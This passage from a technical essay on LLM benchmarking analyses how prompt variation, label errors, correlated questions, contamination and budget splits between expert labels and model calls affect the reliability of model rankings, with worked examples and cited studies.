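Near-duplicate prompts also hide how much the ranking depends on the prompt. With ρ = 0.8, the variance among them is only a fifth of B, so someone who estimates B from that variance will conclude that the prompt barely affects the ranking. Kishore also warns that near-identical paraphrases conceal error.

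To avoid this, prompts need to differ in more than their wording. Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, varied multiple-choice prompts along five dimensions:

| Dimension | Example | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Option labels | Roman numerals or ordinary numerals | 6 |
| Separator between options | Semicolon or vertical bar | 7 |
| Order of options | Original, or correct answer first | 6 |
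| Wording of the instruction | With or without naming the topic | 13 |
| Demonstrations | None or five | 2 |

These combine into 6,552 prompts for each question. The dataset holds about 250 million answers from small open models to 7,800 questions. Each dimension changed accuracy even when the researchers averaged over the other four. Wording alone changed Mistral 7B's accuracy by eight points. The best choices also differed between models. OLMoE was most accurate with Greek letters as option labels, which were only third best for Mistral.

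If each of the five dimensions contributed a fifth of B, two prompts that differed only in wording would share the other four fifths, giving ρ = 0.8. In the worked example, where B is 0.001, adding a second wording would lower the prompt part of the error from 0.0010 to 0.0009. Adding a prompt that differed in all five dimensions would lower it to 0.0005 with the same number of calls. The equal split is invented, but it shows why 13 wordings with the same labels, separators, order and demonstrations can reduce the error less than two prompts that differ in all five dimensions.

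Not every DOVE prompt suits every benchmark. Different option labels may break a strict answer format, demonstrations use up labelled examples, and always putting the correct answer first raises the scores of models that favour the first option. A benchmark maker can still use DOVE's general method, which is to list the prompt features that should not matter and then change several at once.

Near-duplicate prompts are hard to identify from their text alone. Subasic and colleagues used an embedding model to measure how similar their paraphrases were in meaning, then compared this with how well the judges' scores agreed. The correlation was −0.11 and not statistically significant. The paraphrases were all very similar by this measure, which makes a correlation harder to detect, but the result means that a similarity score cannot be used to pick out the useful ones.

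Models' answers are a better guide to whether prompts differ. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that each added paraphrase, up to five, increased the number of different answers models gave to a question. The researchers take this as a sign that the paraphrases were not trivially alike. But rerunning a single prompt at an ordinary temperature would also produce new answers, so the count should be compared with the count from the same number of runs of one prompt. For rankings, the most useful check is whether the gaps between models change more from one prompt to the next than between reruns of the same prompt.

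### Averaging over prompts or taking each model's best

Once several prompts qualify, a benchmark maker must decide how to combine their scores. Averaging the scores ranks models by how well they do under a typical prompt, while taking each model's maximum ranks them by how well they could do after someone tuned the prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues propose both measures, along with a combined score that multiplies the maximum by 1 − (maximum − average).

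The two invented models below show how the measures can disagree.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average | Maximum | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

X would suit a company that can put every customer's request into prompt 1, while Y would suit a chatbot whose users write their own prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the maximum for uses like the company's, the average for developers reporting on a new model, and the combined score for platforms that offer many tasks.

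The choice often changed the models' rankings. On the LMENTRY tasks, LLaMA-based models did about as well as T5-based models when each model was scored on its best instruction, but worse when scores were averaged across instructions. For the vast majority of tasks, the top three models under the original instruction were not the top three by either average or maximum score.

Adding prompts can substitute for adding examples only if each model's scores are averaged across prompts. The average settles towards a fixed value as prompts are added, but the maximum keeps rising, partly because each new prompt is another chance for a lucky score. If 20 prompts are equally good and each score has independent noise of two points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points too high. A developer who tries 20 prompts and reports the best score therefore has an advantage over one who tries a single prompt.

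Messing estimated a similar advantage for Chatbot Arena, where a developer could submit 27 variants of a model and publish only the best result. The estimate used LLM judges in place of human voters. With one judge and one prompt, the expected gain was 56 points on the site's Elo scale. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced it to 32 points.

When Aali and colleagues scored every model with its best prompting method, scores rose by six percentage points on average, and the order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 points ahead. Other changes were less certain. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtook o3 Mini on MMLU-Pro by 2.2 points, but each score had a margin of error of two to three points.

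Most of the improvement came from letting models reason. Average accuracy across models and benchmarks was 61.4% with a structured prompt, 66.2% when the prompt also asked for reasoning, and 66.3% with automatic searches for better instructions and demonstrations. The changes in ranking are therefore mainly evidence about the effect of reasoning, which a benchmark maker should hold constant, and provide little evidence about the effect of choosing among equivalent wordings.

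Finding each model's best prompt also requires labelled examples. Mizrahi and colleagues advise choosing the prompt on one set of examples and testing it on another, so that a lucky score does not count. Aali and colleagues used up to 100 labelled examples per benchmark to compare candidate prompts, and drew demonstrations from a further set. Someone with only 50 labelled examples would have to divide them between choosing prompts and ranking models, even though the reason for using more prompts was to need fewer labels.

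Even 200 examples may be too few to identify the best prompt. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 prompts on three small models, using five random sets of 200 questions each from GSM8K and five from MMLU. Depending on the model and benchmark, three to five different prompts came first across the five sets. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, the best prompt was different in every set.

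The rest of the prompt ranking could be much more stable. For Phi-3 mini on GSM8K, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 between sets, even though three different prompts came first. Du and colleagues found that bad prompts were easy to identify and that the prompts confused with each other were mainly good ones with similar scores. A user who picks the wrong one of these may lose little accuracy, but when two models have close scores, a small difference in how much their chosen prompts happened to help them can determine which model ranks higher.

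Searching through more prompts makes it harder to choose the best one. In DOVE, taking the prompt with the best observed score became reliable only after tens of millions of answers. Habba and colleagues got better results with fewer answers by choosing the best value of each dimension separately, since every answer then provides evidence about one label style, one separator, one order and one wording. Each answer still has to be checked against a known correct answer.

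## What more prompts cannot supply

Every prompt presents the same questions, and the harness checks the answers against the same labels, so extra prompts cannot reduce ranking error below the floor A/N, however well they are chosen. Even that floor is optimistic, because it holds only if the labels are right and the examples are independent draws from everything the benchmark should cover.

### Fifty questions on one topic

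Suppose a hospital wants to rank models on medical knowledge and has 50 labelled questions, all about the heart. Asking each question in ten wordings would give a steadier ranking for heart medicine, but it would not show which model knows most about skin diseases. The hospital would learn more about that from even a few questions on skin diseases.

Perlitz and colleagues measured how much the choice of topics affects the ranking in HELM, which had 37 models, about 65,000 examples and 16 scenarios (groups of one or more datasets). When they redrew the examples within the datasets, the full ranking hardly changed, and a tenth of the examples gave nearly the same order. When they redrew the scenarios, the ranking changed so much that they advised against dropping datasets to save money.

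Part of this contrast comes from HELM's design. It had more than enough examples, about 4,000 per scenario, but too few scenarios. There were only 16, and a random redraw of them leaves out about six. A benchmark with 50 examples may have too few examples as well as too few scenarios.

The same problem appears in ToRR after averaging over all 35 prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads Mixtral 8x22B by 0.09 overall, but Mixtral scores higher on QTSumm, SciGen and NumericNLG, the three datasets in which models write summaries or descriptions. If Ashury-Tahan and colleagues had used only those three, Mixtral would have ranked higher, and testing more table layouts would not have shown how far behind it was at answering questions.

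Some recent rankings depend less on the choice of evaluation datasets. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) ranked nine training datasets by how well models trained on them did in eleven evaluations. Leaving out one evaluation at a time didn't change the order in at least six of the eleven cases, and the rank correlation with the full ranking never fell below 0.90. But leaving out one of eleven evaluations is a much smaller change than redrawing all of HELM's scenarios.

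A small number of examples can be enough if they come from many sources. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares five models that detect harmful content. In 92% of draws, 50 examples from each of seven benchmarks produced the same ranking as 200 from each. This was a fairly easy test because there were only five models to rank.

The mix of questions within a benchmark matters most for models that are nearly tied. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored models on five benchmarks using only questions that did not unexpectedly favour one family of models. The new rankings largely matched the originals, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90 to 0.95, but they warn that leads of less than a point can depend on which questions the benchmark includes.

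### A wrong label stays wrong under every prompt

Suppose two of a benchmark's 50 labels are wrong. Model X answers both questions correctly, while model Y gives the same wrong answers as the labels.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the 48 sound examples | 40 | 39 |
| Answers that match the two wrong labels | 0 | 2 |
| Reported score | 80% | 82% |
| Score with correct labels | 84% | 78% |

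The two wrong labels turn a six-point lead for X into a two-point lead for Y. With ten prompts, each model gives 500 answers, and the harness grades 20 of them against a wrong label. If the models' answers don't change with the prompt, Y stays two points ahead.

Adding examples helps if the labelling errors are unrelated. Another 50 examples might contain two more wrong labels, but these could just as easily favour X. Adding examples doesn't help if the errors have a common cause. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes 300 tax questions whose answers came from a program that left out a rule preventing an amount from falling below zero. Restoring the rule changed 27 answers. Another 300 answers from the faulty program would probably have contained about as many errors.

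Recent audits found error rates well above the 4% in this example. Jin, Choi and colleagues (*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, 2026) checked two benchmarks in which models turn questions into database queries. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026) had physicists review several physics benchmarks, including one with 50 questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions in many fields. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked the answer keys of statistics exams before using them to test models.

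| Benchmark | Examples checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD Mini-Dev (database queries) | 498 | 52.8% had errors |
| Spider 2.0-Snow (database queries) | 121 | 62.8% had errors |
| CMT-Benchmark (physics) | 50 | 29 needed repair and one had to go |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 46% needed revision and 28% remained uncertain |
| ACTM (high-school statistics) | 25 multiple-choice | Two had wrong answers in the key |

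Not all of these faults are wrong labels. Some questions were ambiguous or left out a necessary assumption.

Jin and colleagues also measured the effect on rankings. They took 100 examples from BIRD, corrected the 48 that had errors and ran 16 agents on both versions. The agents moved five places on average. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and went from seventh to a tie for first. The rankings before and after correction correlated at only 0.32. Some of this movement may be noise, because the corrections changed some questions as well as answers.

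The uncorrected ranking was nevertheless quite reliable. Its correlation with the ranking on all 1,534 uncorrected examples was 0.85. Someone who tested reliability by drawing other examples from BIRD would have found reasonable agreement and might never have suspected errors in the labels.

Errors don't always change the order this much. On CMT-Benchmark, the repairs raised the scores of three leading models by 26 to 32 points without changing their order. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that correcting labels in a sample of difficult images raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.90, which means about 5% of model pairs changed order.

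The models' answers can help find bad labels. *Beyond Accuracy* found the two errors in the ACTM key by rechecking every question on which at most one model matched the key. Extra prompts could make this check more useful, because a strong model that contradicts the label under every wording is a better reason to recheck it than a single unexpected answer. But the check misses a wrong label that several models match. Such a label is especially likely to distort the ranking, because it raises some models' scores and lowers others'.

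### Questions that models fail together

Fifty correctly labelled questions can still provide less evidence than fifty independent ones. If five questions use the same table, a model that misunderstands one of the column headings may get all five wrong.

The correction has the same form as the one for similar prompts. If questions come in groups of m, and the model-by-example effects within a group have a correlation of ρ, then

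effective number of examples = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten groups of five questions and ρ = 0.5, the 50 questions are worth about 17 independent ones. Extra prompts average out noise in the answers to those questions, but the floor stays at about A/17, rather than the A/50 that 50 independent questions would give.

*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) looked for related questions in four benchmarks, with 8 to 14 models on each. It compared the models' actual results with results shuffled among the questions separately for each model. Models got the same questions right and wrong more often than chance would explain. Giving related questions different weights moved some models by up to five places in the ranking.

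Similarity in wording explained these patterns on only one benchmark, a news-summarising task. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the reasons people gave for a model's mistakes, such as poor arithmetic, explained the patterns better. Removing questions that look alike may therefore leave many that test the same weakness.

These results overstate the problem for rankings, because shuffling also removes differences in difficulty. Two questions that every model fails look closely related in this analysis, but they do not favour any model, so labelling them does not help to rank the models. If all the models fail 20 of 50 questions under every prompt, only the other 30 can affect the order.

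*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) shows that the effect of grouping can be hard to predict. It resampled the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which come from different software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent put 13 models in the leading tier. Allowing for effects shared within a repository reduced that tier to four, although this might be expected to increase the uncertainty and enlarge the tier. The number of examples alone therefore doesn't show how well a benchmark can separate the best models.

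### Memorised examples

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training, a problem called contamination. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that using many table formats reduces the benefit of memorisation, because they expect the memory to depend on the exact text. If a model succeeds on an example in only one of 35 formats because it memorised that version, it scores 1/35 of a point, compared with half a point if there were only two formats. They acknowledge that contamination may still affect their results.

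Their argument fails if a model retains the content of an example and not just its text. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training models on reworded test questions raised their accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by up to 22 points. In another experiment, such training also improved accuracy on held-out questions from the same benchmark. Even new examples may not solve the problem if they closely resemble the old ones.

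Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested rewording more directly. They trained ten models on the questions and answers of five benchmarks, then tested whether 20 ways of changing the questions cancelled the resulting advantage. The table shows results for two benchmarks after the milder of two training methods. "Resistance" is the share of questions on which a model's result was the same before and after this training. "Fidelity" is the share on which an untrained model got the same result on the original and changed versions.

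| Version | MMLU resistance | MMLU fidelity | RepliQA resistance | RepliQA fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Synonyms | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Chinese translation | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Several changes combined (MPA) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Translation worked well on RepliQA, whose questions concern fictional people and places, but not on MMLU. None of the 20 methods was significantly better than the original questions on all five benchmarks. Heavier changes could also make the label wrong. For example, one rewrite of "At what age can you vote?" specified the United States, so the original answer no longer applied.

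Sun and colleagues did not test table layouts, but models can also know the contents of public tables. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to pick out real rows or missing values from five options. They found evidence of contamination in four of eight well-known datasets, including some where models could not reproduce rows word for word. However, a model only had to beat random guessing, which it might also do using general knowledge. None of the eight datasets is in ToRR, though many of ToRR's tables come from Wikipedia, which models have probably seen in training.

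A lower score after rewording does not prove that a model memorised the original. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found many cases where models failed the original question but answered a paraphrase correctly. Familiarity does not necessarily explain a high score either. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) found that the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the medical exam questions from their answer options alone, but were still accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct.

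Contamination matters for a ranking when it helps some models more than others. A model trained on the whole benchmark could lead under every prompt and on every sample of examples. New questions that its developer has never seen would be a better check than more wordings of the old ones.

### A few questions per language or specialty

A ranking based on 50 examples may be good enough overall but unreliable within the specialty a user cares about. Suppose the examples cover five specialties, with ten in each. In the earlier worked example, where A is 0.05, the gap between two models has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points over all 50 examples, even with unlimited prompts. Within one specialty, the standard error is 10 points, so even a 15-point lead could easily be due to chance.

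This is a realistic problem for benchmarks that need expert labels. CritPt, one of the physics benchmarks Ansari and colleagues reviewed, has 70 challenges covering most frontier areas of physics. If it covered seven areas equally, each would have ten. Ansari and colleagues could audit only 56 because they lacked the people and expertise to check the rest. Larger sets can have the same problem. Nananukul and Kejriwal used 1,000 questions from MedMCQA, an Indian medical exam benchmark, but these cover 21 subjects, an average of about 48 questions each.

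Splitting a benchmark by language has the same effect. *PolyRoute* (2026) compares 13 systems in twelve languages and in text that mixes languages. With all the test examples combined, it separated 55 of the 78 pairs of systems but could not separate some systems as much as 4.7 points apart. If each language had a twelfth of the examples, the margins of error would be about 3.5 times as wide, so a gap of 16 points might go undetected.

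*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) makes no recommendation for tasks in languages with too little benchmark data to support a ranking. When only one dataset is available, its recommendation is conditional, because the researchers cannot check whether the ranking would hold on another.

Translating the same 50 examples into every language would give each language 50 examples without requiring new answers. It would show which models handle those questions best in Icelandic, for example, but it would not add questions about Icelandic law or literature. Someone who knows the language would also have to check the translations. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) examined flaws in Icelandic benchmarks, some of which were machine-translated, but did not measure how much those flaws change model rankings.

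## Dividing a budget between labels and model calls

A benchmark maker pays for a label once per example but for a call every time a model answers. Calls can be cheap, as in ToRR, where Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used 110 to 140 million tokens per model, or roughly 3,200 to 4,100 per call. Most of these were input tokens, since answers were capped at 512 tokens. At about half a cent per call, running one example with one prompt on all 14 models cost about seven cents.

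Let L be the price of a label and K the price of one call to every model. A benchmark with N examples and P prompts per example then costs

cost = N × (L + P × K)

At K = $0.07, a $20 label costs as much as showing an example to all 14 models in 286 layouts, and a $0.10 label costs as much as showing it to them in one or two.

K is higher for agents and for models that reason at length. It also grows with the number of models tested over the benchmark's life, because each new model can reuse the labels but needs its own calls. A benchmark maker who expects to rank 140 similar models instead of 14 should plan with a K of $0.70. The examples below use a K of $0.50.

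### Giving each example its own prompts

In a crossed design, adding examples doesn't reduce the B/P part of the error, because every example appears under the same prompts. A benchmark maker can avoid this by drawing new prompts for each example. One table might appear as CSV and HTML, the next as JSON and Markdown. Lucky matches between models and prompts then average out over all N × P combinations, and the ranking error becomes

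error = A/N + (B + C)/(NP)

The table compares the two approaches using the values from the earlier worked example (A = 0.05, B = 0.001, C = 0.10).

| Examples | Prompts per example | Error with shared prompts | Error with own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.00400 | 0.00302 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.00250 | 0.00151 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.00250 | 0.00201 |

With shared prompts, 100 examples under one prompt and 50 under two had the same error. When each example has its own prompts, the design with 100 examples has the lower error. Both designs average B + C over 100 answers per model, but the A term is half as large with 100 examples as with 50. In this case, for a fixed number of calls, new examples always reduce the error more than new prompts for old examples, so the only reason to add prompts is to save money on labels.

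Giving each example its own prompts still helps a benchmark maker who can't afford more labels. Fifty examples with two prompts each have a lower error than 100 examples under one shared prompt, and matching that error with a shared prompt would take about 149 examples. Switching from a shared prompt to a separate one for each example needs no extra labels or model calls.

All the models must get the same prompts for a given example. Otherwise, a model that happened to get more questions with typos, for instance, would look worse than it is.

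The prompts don't all have to be unique. If the maker draws them from a pool, an error of about B divided by the size of the pool remains, however many examples there are. In the worked example, a pool of 20 prompts leaves an error of only 0.00005, and 20 prompts are few enough to check by hand.

Perlitz and colleagues tested a version of this design on HELM, which runs each example with all three of its sets of demonstrations. They found that spending the same number of calls on randomly drawn pairs of an example and a set of demonstrations gave more reliable results. They expect the benefit to be larger with more than three prompts to draw from.

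Their result is of little use to someone who is short of labels, because the random design also used more labeled examples. With 3,000 calls, for instance, HELM's method covers 1,000 examples, while random pairs can cover nearly 3,000. Both methods use the same three prompts, so under the variance model the gain comes from the extra examples. HELM already had those labels, but anyone building a new benchmark would have to pay for them.

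Giving each example its own prompt also makes problems harder to diagnose. A crossed table, which scores every example with every prompt, shows whether one prompt lowers scores unusually far or favours one model. With only one prompt per example, B cannot be distinguished from C. A small crossed test before the main run can supply the missing information.

### How many prompts each example should get

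With a budget T, the maker can afford N = T/(L + PK) examples. Putting this into the error formula for own prompts gives

error = (A + (B + C)/P) × (L + PK) / T

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on P. One is AKP, which grows with each added prompt because money spent on calls no longer buys examples. The other is (B + C)L/P, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of prompts is

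P = √((B + C)L / (AK))

If K is $0.50 and a label costs $20, this gives about nine prompts per example. If a label costs ten cents, it gives 0.6, which in practice means one prompt. In ToRR, calling every model once costs seven cents, which raises the best number of prompts for a $20 label to 24.

The next table shows what $2,450 buys with $20 labels and K = $0.50.

| Prompts per example | Examples | Spent on labels | Spent on calls | Error with own prompts | Error with shared prompts |
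|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | $2,380 | $60 | 0.00127 | 0.00226 |
| 2 | 116 | $2,320 | $116 | 0.00087 | 0.00136 |
| 4 | 111 | $2,220 | $222 | 0.00068 | 0.00093 |
| 9 | 100 | $2,000 | $450 | 0.00061 | 0.00072 |
| 20 | 81 | $1,620 | $810 | 0.00068 | 0.00073 |

Using nine prompts instead of one leaves room for 19 fewer examples, but it halves the error with own prompts. The exact number of prompts matters little, since using either four or 20 gives an error within about 11% of the lowest. With shared prompts, the best number is slightly higher, about 12, because extra prompts must also average out B.

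When labels are cheap, the advice reverses, and the budget is better spent on more examples than on more prompts per example. At ten cents per label, $100 buys either 166 examples with one prompt each, for an error of 0.0009, or 21 examples with nine prompts each, for an error three times as large.

The formula depends on (B + C)/A, which varies between benchmarks. If C were 0.02 instead of 0.10, the best number of prompts for a $20 label would fall from nine to four. A benchmark maker therefore needs fewer prompts when the models answer consistently, even if labels are expensive.

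*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar square-root rule for dividing a fixed number of LLM-judge calls between testing more items and repeating the calls on each item. Repeats can be worthwhile even though the rule includes no price for labels, because one part of the call noise falls faster with repeats than with new items.

### Examples first, then prompts, on MMLU

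Messing's budget test on MMLU, in which the best plan used every question before adding prompts, covered 200 questions, three models, three temperatures and four prompts. The budget was only for calls, as the questions already had answers. There were three plans:

- The "naive" plan used one prompt and asked each question three times.
- The "standard" plan used one prompt and asked as many different questions as possible, once each.
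- The guided plan estimated the sources of variance from a pilot of 30 questions, then used those estimates to decide whether to add questions, prompts or repeats.

Messing simulated each plan 1,000 times for every combination of model and temperature, and compared the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy. The naive plan's error was 1.6 to 2.4 times the guided plan's at every budget. The standard plan's error was about twice the guided plan's at the larger budgets, after both had run out of questions.

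Using up the questions first agrees with the cost formula, which gives one prompt per example when labels are free.

Messing's confidence intervals for the guided plan contained the true value at least 97% of the time, slightly more often than the intended 95%. The naive plan's intervals contained it only 91% and 93% of the time at the two smallest budgets.

Averaging over prompts probably halved the error because the true value was accuracy on the same 200 questions. Once a plan had asked all of them, the choice of questions no longer added error, and prompts made up much of what remained. The benefit should be much smaller for predicting accuracy on new questions, because differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in estimated accuracy and prompts for only 2.7%.

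The 80% is also of little use for judging rankings, because it mostly reflects difficulty that all the models share. Anand makes the related point that Messing's analysis treats the test item, not the model, as the thing being measured.

The share that matters for ranking is the 10.5% from differences in which questions each model found hard. The comparable share for prompts is at most 2.7%, because that figure includes effects common to all the models. These shares are for 200 questions and four prompts, so A was at least 190 times B. For ranking the three models under shared prompts, adding a second prompt would therefore help more than doubling the questions only if there were already more than about 190 questions. The threshold for ToRR was about 50, if its two designs really tied. Three models and four prompts are too few for a precise estimate, but the comparison suggests that extra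 prompts improve MMLU rankings less than they improve rankings on table tasks.

### Estimating scores under 100 prompts

Some users need to know how a model does under unusually good or bad prompts as well as on average. Running every example under 100 prompts would answer this, but at 100 times the cost of one. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which estimates the full table from a small part of it. For each language model, it works as follows:

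1. Choose pairs of an example and a prompt so that every example and every prompt appears about equally often, and run the model on those pairs.
2. Estimate how hard each example is and how much each prompt helps.
3. Use these estimates to predict the probability of a correct answer in every cell that the model did not run.
4. Average the real and predicted scores for each prompt.

The prediction comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models developed for school exams. If θ is how much a prompt helps and β is how hard an example is, then

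probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A prompt with θ = 1 gives a 73% chance of a correct answer on an example with β = 0 and a 27% chance on one with β = 2. Other versions of PromptEval estimate θ from the prompt's text, so that results from one prompt improve the estimates for similar prompts.

Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU's 57 subjects under 100 prompt templates. Their method, PromptEval, accurately estimated how a model's scores were spread across the templates using 2% of the calls in the full table, as many as two ordinary single-prompt evaluations. Estimating the median score took only about 200 calls per subject, while estimating scores for the best and worst few percent of prompts took more.

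PromptEval is most useful for rankings based on something other than the average. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest ranking by the 5th percentile across prompts for products whose users know little about prompting, and by the 95th for teams with an expert prompt writer. To rank models by their average, a benchmark maker can average the scores from a balanced sample of examples and prompts, without predicting the missing scores.

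The method saves model calls but not labels, because it needs a correct answer for every example it uses. It estimates performance on that set of examples, so the A/N part of the ranking error remains. Its basic model also assumes that a helpful prompt helps on every example. If a prompt layout causes trouble only with long tables, the predictions for those tables will be too high.

The MMLU data also show that the need for many prompts depends on what the evaluation is for. Llama 3 70B had the highest average score across all subjects under every template, but within a single subject, most models' accuracy varied by around ten points between templates. A company choosing a model for law or medicine would therefore have more reason to test several prompts than someone looking for the best model overall.

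### Spending calls where answers vary

Repeating a question provides little new information if the model has answered it correctly under every prompt. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, proposes giving more calls to questions whose scores change with the wording. The evaluator first asks each question a few times, then divides the remaining calls in proportion to the standard deviation of each question's scores. A question that a model answers correctly half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one it answers correctly 98% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the first should get about 3.6 times as many calls.

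In a short pilot, a model may answer a question correctly three times in a row by chance. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the question gets no further calls. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by combining information from all the questions, so that no estimate reaches zero.

They tested their method on 1,024 answers per question from each of six Qwen models. The method reduced the variance of a model's score by an average of 13% with eight calls per question and 34% with 64, compared with asking every question equally often. Knowing each question's true variability in advance would have reduced the variance by about 60%, so the limits of the pilot prevented much of the possible gain.

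Other methods decide how many times to run each question. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided 1,100 outputs between different programming tasks and repeats of the same tasks. Their confidence intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, and the median reduction across all 16 was 30.6%. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) stopped sampling each question once its estimate was precise enough. In a test with 200 questions and ten planned runs of each, this removed 57% to 97% of the runs without changing the overall conclusions. Benchmarks that run each question only once can't save runs this way.

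None of these methods reduces the number of labels needed to cover the same questions. In the $2,450 plan with nine prompts, model calls cost $450, so making a third fewer calls would pay for only seven more labels. The savings matter more for agents, where a single attempt can cost more than a dollar.

These methods are also designed to estimate one model's score precisely. Model X may answer a question inconsistently while model Y answers it consistently, so a benchmark maker who wants a ranking should look at how much the gaps between models vary and give every model the same prompts.

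### Choosing examples that separate the models

Another way to save labels is to skip questions that every model would get right or every model would get wrong, since they cannot affect the ranking. Test designers call an example discriminating if strong models tend to solve it and weak ones don't.

Anand used an LLM judge to score models' answers to candidate questions, then kept the questions on which the scores differed most. In a pilot with 15 systems, this raised the variance between systems from 0.0027 to 0.70, though the size of the increase is uncertain because the two sets had different numbers of questions. In the main study, differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variance on the selected questions, compared with 19.2% on Arena-Hard, an existing benchmark. The selected set was therefore good, but no better than the best public one.

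Anand could select questions without expert labels because a judge did the scoring. Many other selection methods start from a fully labeled benchmark and find about 100 examples that reproduce its scores. They reduce the cost of testing the next model but not the cost of labeling the benchmark.

Selecting the examples that best separate models may also make the ranking depend more on the prompt. For the 12 models tested under 26 configurations, Parupudi found a correlation of 0.28 between how well a question separated the models and how often their answers to it changed between right and wrong. For the 100 questions that best separated the models, an average of 96% of models changed their result under at least one configuration, compared with 85% for all the questions.

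Some correlation is expected, because a question that every model gets right under every configuration scores low on both discrimination and prompt sensitivity. The result still matters to someone who keeps only the discriminating questions, because those are the questions whose results change with the prompt.

The effect on first place was small. The number of models that came first under at least one configuration rose from four with the full set of questions to an average of 5.1 with 100 random questions and 5.7 with the 100 most discriminating. Many questions had equal discrimination scores, so 64 of those 100 were picked at random from ties. Depending on which were picked, the number of models that came first ranged from four to seven. Most of the loss of stability therefore came from using fewer questions, and choosing the most discriminating ones added a little.

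A benchmark maker who selects examples this way should test them under several prompts and with models that were not used to select them. Otherwise, the selection may favour questions that separated the old models only under the original prompt.

### Stretching expert labels with a judge

A benchmark maker may have 1,000 unlabelled questions but enough money for only 50 expert labels. Prediction-powered inference uses both. An LLM judge scores the models on all 1,000 questions, and experts supply answers for a random 50. The estimate of the gap between two models is then

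gap = average gap according to the judge + average correction from the expert labels

Suppose the judge puts model X six points ahead over the 1,000 questions. On the 50 labelled questions, the judge gives X a seven-point lead, but the expert labels give it only four. The correction is minus three points, so the final estimate is a three-point lead. Even if the judge consistently favours X, the correction removes that bias on average.

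The number of labels saved depends on how closely the judge agrees with the experts from question to question. In the worked example, ignoring the effect of the prompt, the gap between two models on a single question has a variance of 0.30. With 50 labels alone, the average gap has a variance of 0.30/50, or 0.0060. If the difference between the judge's gap and the experts' has a variance of only 0.10, and the judge's own gaps have a variance of 0.30, the combined estimate has a variance of about 0.10/50 + 0.30/1,000, or 0.0023. Reaching that variance with labels alone would take about 130 of them. If the judge's errors varied as much as the gap, the judge would save no labels.

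Unlike extra prompts, a judge reduces the A/N part of the error, because it lets the maker use unlabelled questions on other topics. The 50 labelled questions must still be a random sample of all 1,000. If they were all about the heart, the correction might be wrong for questions about the skin.

### Stopping once the order is clear

Human preferences are another kind of expensive label. People compare two models' answers and choose the better one, so each judgement normally gives information about only one pair of models. A benchmark maker can avoid many of these judgements by comparing fewer pairs and stopping early when one model is clearly better.

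*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas. A standard sorting algorithm chooses which models to compare and can skip pairs whose order follows from earlier results. For each comparison, the method collects judgements until the evidence for one model passes a threshold.

The evidence accumulates like winnings from a series of bets. Each model starts with a score of 1. With one possible stake size and questions drawn at random, every vote for a model multiplies its score by 1.5, and every vote against it halves the score. For an error rate of 5%, the comparison stops when either score reaches 20. Eight votes in a row for the same model are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26, but closely matched models need many more. The method also allows a higher error rate for pairs that take many votes to separate,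 especially when getting their order wrong would do little harm.

The researchers simulated the method with existing preference data. Agreement is the percentage of preferences consistent with the final ranking, and a random ranking scores about 50%. The adaptive results below come from the version that uses quicksort.

| Data | Models | Agreement using all judgements | Agreement with adaptive ranking | Judgements used |
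|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 62.6% | 61.0% | 9.7% |
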